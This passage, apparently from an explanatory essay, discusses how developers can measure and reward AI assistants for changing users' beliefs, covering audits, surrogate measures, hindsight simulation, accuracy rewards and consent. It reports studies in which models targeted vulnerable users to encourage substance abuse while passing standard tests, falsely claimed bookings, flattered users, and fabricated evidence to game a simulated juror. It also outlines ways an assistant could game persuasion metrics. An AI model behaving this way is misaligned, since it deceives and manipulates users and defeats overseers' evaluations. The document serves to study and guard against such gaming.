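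An audit of average belief change can miss harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some of these users gave positive ratings when the model encouraged harmful behaviour such as substance abuse. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from cues about their character and encouraged the harmful behaviour only with them. Its scores on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy did not change.

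Suppose an assistant learned to shift the beliefs of 2% of its users by 20 points and had no effect on everyone else. The average effect would be 0.4 points, and detecting it would take about 31,000 people per group. If the developer knew which users were susceptible and tested only them, 13 people per group would be enough. Audits should therefore include extra people from groups that seem vulnerable, and someone should read the conversations that received the highest rewards. Williams and colleagues also recommend inspecting outputs from the conversations used in training, because general tests may not contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

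Automated safeguards only partly worked in these experiments. Adding ordinary safety data to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. In one setting, the model had learned to claim to have booked a ticket when the booking had failed. Using a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data stopped these false claims, but the first model then learned to talk users out of booking.

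A related problem reached real users a few months later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released on 25 April 2025, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had weakened the main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI had tested the update before release, but it had no test aimed at sycophancy. According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, the usual evaluations and small user trials showed nothing wrong, and OpenAI went ahead although some experts had raised concerns about the model's style.

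The release test for an assistant trained on concessions should measure users' private beliefs directly. The developer should write down in advance what result will stop the release, such as belief change per concession falling by more than a fifth from the previous version. Otherwise, the developer can easily explain away a bad result when the rest of the product looks good.

Gates also become less reliable as a developer tests more versions. Suppose a version passes if it shows a statistically significant gain in belief change over its predecessor. A version with no real gain has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the developer tests ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%. Retesting each passing version with new participants and new claims would catch most of these false passes.

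### Adjusting what a concession earns

A developer can also keep the concession reward but use audits to decide how much reward each class of concession earns. Suppose users who make a full reversal lower their private ratings by 20 points more than the control group, and users who give a bare assent lower theirs by 2 points more. A full reversal would then earn ten times as much reward as a bare assent. The assistant would still receive a score for every conversation, but would gain little from getting users to type "ok".

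These values are rough. An audit of 1,000 users that contains 100 full reversals measures the average belief change for full reversals to within about 3.5 points. The values also depend on who concedes. If most people who fully reversed were already open-minded, getting stubborn users to say the same words may not change their beliefs by 20 points.

Training makes the values go out of date. Suppose full reversals rise from 10% to 30% of conversations, and the developer still values each at 20 points of belief change. The developer then credits the assistant with 0.3 × 20 = 6 points per user. If the next audit finds that a full reversal now reflects a change of only 7 points, the true figure is 0.3 × 7 = 2.1. The assistant has learned an easier way to get people to write "I was wrong", and it is rewarded at the old value until the audit. Auditing more often limits the damage but costs more.

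### Training a model to predict survey answers

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues made the most direct attempt to turn surveys into a fast score. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations with known survey results to predict belief change, at any point, from the conversation so far. They used the resulting reward model, a second model that scores replies, to pick the most persuasive of several candidate replies at each turn.

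They compared this with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learned to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first study. They tested both methods, separately and together, on a small and a large version of Llama 3.1.

| Method | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Picking replies with the reward model | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
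| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |

With the reward model, the small Llama's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

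Imitation may have failed because changes in rating are a noisy measure of how good the arguments were. A large change could follow good arguments, but the participant could also have been easy to persuade or have moved the slider by chance. In those cases, copying the conversation would teach a model little about persuasion. The reward model learned from far more conversations and compared replies to the same person at the same moment, so that person's general openness couldn't favour one reply over another.

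The reward model favoured replies with more factual claims, adding about one per conversation. The resulting loss of accuracy was small, but it fits a pattern across the experiments, in which the conditions with the most claims tended to be more persuasive and less accurate. In the conditions that a separate analysis predicted would be most persuasive, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The errors themselves don't seem to have increased persuasion, since the large Llama made more false claims but was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to use fabricated information. This suggests that a developer could penalise false claims without losing much persuasive effect.

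The experiment was also a fairly mild test of the reward model, which was used only to choose among replies that the persuader would have written anyway. Reinforcement learning would change the persuader to produce replies that score well, including some that score well only because the reward model overrates them. Han and colleagues saw something similar when one of their persuaders improved against the simulated listener used in training but got worse against another. New surveys on the current assistant would reveal such errors, but at £3 per person, collecting another 56,283 conversations would cost about £169,000. The reward model also learned from ratings given just after the chat, so it can't distinguish a lasting change of mind from a brief one, or from a wish to please the researchers.

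### Predicting delayed ratings from early ones

A surrogate is an early measure that researchers use to predict a later outcome, as doctors use tumour size to predict survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several surrogates into one prediction of the long-term outcome. Researchers use an older dataset to learn how the surrogates predict that outcome. In a new experiment, they measure the treatment's effect on the surrogates and convert it into a predicted long-term effect.

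Suppose that in older surveys, the best prediction of people's ratings after six months gave a weight of 0.1 to the immediate rating and 0.5 to the rating after two weeks. If a new version of an assistant lowers these ratings by 6 and 3 points, its predicted effect after six months is

0.1 × (−6) + 0.5 × (−3) = −2.1 points

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California with nine years of employment data. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the long-term effect on average employment, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of direct measurement.

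The method depends on three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** who receives the treatment is effectively random, given what the researchers know about people beforehand. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy:** the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the early measures. This fails if an assistant persuades users to stop reading the local newspaper, because that could change their ratings after six months without affecting the ratings at two weeks.
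- **Comparability:** the early measures predict the outcome in the same way in both datasets. This fails if a new version of the assistant produces a kind of belief change that fades faster than before.

An early measure can also predict the outcome without causing it. People who were already losing faith in a claim may readily lower their ratings after a chat and then keep lowering them on their own. Getting other people to give the same early answer wouldn't produce the same later result. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that such hidden common causes can cause long-term effects to be overestimated. In the worst case, the early measure rises while the outcome it should predict falls.

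Technology companies have the most practical experience with surrogates, though mostly for predicting how much people will use a product. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), a study of experiments at Netflix, compared decisions based on a surrogate index with decisions based on two months of data. Of the changes that would have been approved using the index, 79% also passed using the two-month data. Using the index would have identified 65% of all the changes that passed using the two-month data.

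*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. Participants agreed that effects rarely change direction over time. In one exception, Facebook stopped demoting clickbait and similar content for a random group of users, who were more active than other users after a month but less active after two years. Participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate for a long-term effect, which is the short-term effect on the same measure, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. For beliefs, that would be the immediate effect multiplied by the retained share. Because retained shares have ranged from 14% to nearly 100%, a developer would need a separate conversion factor for each kind of claim.

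One participant in the workshop described how optimisation can ruin a surrogate. A platform might find that people who are active after 7 days are often active after 60 days, and start sending everyone a notification every 7 days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60 as well. An assistant rewarded for two-week ratings could do the same by reminding users of its argument on day 13. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a good long-term experiment, even for a company that can run only a few.

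A developer choosing between a few finished versions can use delayed ratings as they arrive. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this for podcast recommendations at Spotify. It uses a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options and shifts towards those that seem to work best. Each podcast's reward was the number of days on which people engaged with it in the 59 days after a recommendation. Each day, the algorithm predicted that total from the days observed so far. After a few days, the predictions were accurate enough for it to start moving recommendations away from weak podcasts.

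The same algorithm could assign users to five versions of an assistant and reduce the use of weak ones before the one-month ratings came in. But it assumes that new options develop like similar ones in the past. If past versions retained 40% of a 5-point effect and a new one retains 10%, the algorithm will predict a remaining effect of 2 points when the actual one is 0.5. The delayed ratings would correct this error, but by then many users would have talked with the weaker version. Daily surveys would also cost money and keep reminding people of their earlier answers, whereas Spotify can record listening every day at almost no cost.

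### Showing people the outcome first

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) deals with delayed consequences by simulating what happens after the conversation. A shopping assistant may earn a good rating by telling a customer that a television has a feature it lacks, if the customer rates it before discovering the truth. In hindsight simulation, a language model predicts what the customer would buy and whether it would meet their needs. The evaluator sees this predicted outcome before rating the assistant.

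Researchers used simulated customers to train assistants with and without hindsight, then tested the assistants with 200 people. Satisfaction was measured on a scale from 1 to 5. Purchases were scored separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and a purchase that didn't meet the person's requirement scored −1. A purchase that met it scored up to 1, with higher scores for cheaper choices.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
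|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction just after the chat | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Quality of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Wanted to return the item | 64% | 23% |

Satisfaction just after the chat hardly distinguished the two assistants, although one of them had misled many customers. Concessions are likely to have the same weakness, because the user makes them before checking anything.

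Hindsight simulation assumes that what the assistant says can't influence the simulated outcome. A television's resolution doesn't depend on the sales pitch, so the simulator can ignore the conversation when working it out. Even if the simulator is sometimes wrong, the assistant can't benefit by causing its mistakes. The number of shops that closed in a city that banned cars doesn't depend on the conversation either, so an evaluator could learn the figure before judging whether the assistant had helped.

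The assumption fails if the outcome is whether the user will still believe the claim in three months. That outcome depends on the conversation, so the simulator has to read the conversation, and the assistant can learn to write whatever keeps the simulated user convinced. Hindsight simulation is therefore better suited to checking whether a belief is correct than whether it will last.

### How an assistant can game the measures

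An assistant can raise its average belief change by choosing easier subjects. Suppose it moves ratings by 10 points on obscure by-laws and by 2 on closing the city centre to cars. If by-laws make up 20% of its conversations, the average is 3.6 points. If it steers conversations towards by-laws until they make up 60%, the average rises to 6.8, although the assistant argues no better than before. Fixing the claims beforehand and comparing versions of the assistant claim by claim removes this advantage. An assistant can also concentrate on users who are easy to move, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

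The assistant can also raise the average change by driving away the people it fails to persuade. If 20 of 100 users change by 20 points and the others don't change, the average is 4 points. If 40 of the unpersuaded users find the chat so tiresome that they skip the survey, the average among the remaining 60 is 6.7. Counting missing answers as no change removes this incentive.

Rewarding any revision of belief lets an assistant raise its score by moving the same user back and forth. If a user's rating goes from 80 to 60, back to 80 and down to 60 again over three chats, the assistant has caused 60 points of revision but a net change of 20. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) avoids this within a conversation by rewarding each rise in a simulated listener's belief and subtracting each fall. The rewards then add up to the difference between the final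 and initial belief, but someone has to decide in advance which direction counts as a rise.

Users can be coached on how to answer surveys. Moore and colleagues offered human persuaders $1 for every 20 points by which they moved their partner's rating, up to $5. A persuader might just ask the partner for a different number. An assistant could also ask users to promise that they will "stand by" their new view in the survey. The polling company's reworded survey described earlier would make coaching harder. Rewarding actions also has problems, since an assistant that earned points for petition signatures could get them by prompting people who already agreed to sign.

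Wei and colleagues observed coaching and fabrication when they rewarded belief change in a simulation. Their models acted as prosecutors in 1,121 historical criminal cases from London's Old Bailey court. After each of three arguments, a simulated juror reported the probability that it would convict, and the prosecutor's reward was mainly the total rise in that probability. With a juror who began at 10%, one model, Qwen3-4B, produced an average rise of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after 100 steps, out of a possible 90. Over the same training, it went from inventing about one piece of evidence per case to more than six. It also began using lines such as "I urge you to update your belief", which address the measurement more than the evidence.

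The models did not invent every claim deliberately. When the researchers later asked the trained models whether the invented claims were true, the models often said they were, and they became worse at recognising such claims as training went on. Teaching a model to recognise invented evidence almost perfectly did little to reduce its use of dishonest and coercive tactics.

Wei and colleagues also tried to prevent these tactics. Telling the models which tactics were unacceptable and training them on honest examples each helped a little at first, but both effects faded during reinforcement learning. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each kind of unacceptable tactic worked better. It more than halved their use, though persuasion then improved by only about a quarter. Combining the penalty with honest examples from a stronger model worked best. These experiments had no human listeners, so they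 show which tactics the reward encourages, but not how often those tactics would work on people.

### Belief change and intellectual growth

A developer might reward an assistant for changing users' minds, to counteract flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, and that flattering conversations left users more convinced they were right. An assistant that sometimes gives users good reasons to reconsider would be an improvement. But a reward for belief change also penalises the assistant when a user is right and keeps their view.

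A change can even make someone's beliefs less accurate. In 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 11.9 points when instructed to argue for them and lowered it by 12.9 points when instructed to argue against them. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to a fact-checking model. People also rated the AI that promoted the theories as more informative and less adversarial, so asking users how much they learned wouldn't have revealed the problem.

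Where the truth is known, a developer can reward accuracy. If the rating is expressed as a probability p, and the truth is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, then

reward = (p before − truth)² − (p after − truth)²

If a user's confidence in a false claim drops from 0.8 to 0.5, the assistant gets a reward of 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39. The same drop on a true claim gives a reward of 0.04 − 0.25 = −0.21. The assistant therefore gains nothing by talking people out of correct beliefs, as long as the developer has the facts right.

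A balanced-direction test checks whether an assistant is more persuasive when it argues for the truth. Researchers randomly instruct it to argue for or against each claim, then compare the effects. Costello and colleagues ran this test on GPT-4o with its usual instructions. In a separate sample, they added an instruction to use only accurate arguments.

| Instructions | Raised belief when arguing for the theory | Lowered belief when arguing against it | Average change | Difference in favour of debunking |
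|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 11.9 | 12.9 | 12.4 | 1.0 |
| Only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 7.8 | 6.4 |

A developer who rewarded belief change alone would choose the usual instructions. But the added instruction reduced the AI's ability to debunk a theory only slightly and removed most of its ability to promote one, so it gave true claims a much larger advantage over false ones.

Neither test fits questions that depend mainly on values, such as whether cleaner air is worth longer journeys. For those questions, a developer can test whether users understand the strongest reasons on each side, whatever they decide. Even on factual questions, accurate beliefs don't prove growth, because someone can hold them just by deferring to the assistant. A better test is to give people a new problem without the assistant's help. After a conversation about shops in one city, researchers could show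 them figures from another city, including some misleading ones, and see whether they judge the evidence better than a control group does.

### Consent and privacy

Linking a person's survey answers to their chats creates a record of what they believe, what they told the assistant and which arguments persuaded them. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes how agreeable replies could encourage people to share increasingly sensitive details, which someone could then use to influence them. Someone could therefore use this record to manipulate people, even if a developer created it to check for manipulation.

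Users should agree to the linking separately from the assistant's general terms, and should know whether the developer will use their answers only for an audit or also for training. Some people will accept the audit but refuse to help make a product more persuasive. If someone withdraws, the developer can delete their answers from an audit, but deleting them from a training dataset doesn't remove their influence on a model already trained on it. The consent form should give the date after which users can no longer keep their answers from influencing the model.

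An outside research team could match surveys to chats with a random code, label the concessions and return only each conversation's version, claim, concession class and ratings to the developer. Transcripts can identify people even with names removed, because people mention their jobs, families and illnesses. Even the short record could identify someone who discussed an unusual claim, so the team should combine rare claims into broader groups before returning the data.

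Asking for consent changes who takes part. If one user in ten agrees, the developer has to invite 11,100 people for a study that needs 1,110, and those who agree may trust the assistant more than the rest. The developer can compare the total concession rates of participants and other users without linking the other users' data. If the rates differ greatly, the audit would be weak evidence about users who declined.

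Some tests expose people to arguments that the researchers know are misleading. Williams and colleagues used simulated users partly because repeatedly deploying their harmful models to real people would have raised ethical problems. Costello and colleagues used real participants, but afterwards told them if the AI had misled them, then had the AI correct its false claims in a second conversation. In the experiment with a version of GPT-4o stripped of its safeguards, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. A developer running such a test on ordinary users would have to make sure that the correction reached all of them, including those who closed the chat early.
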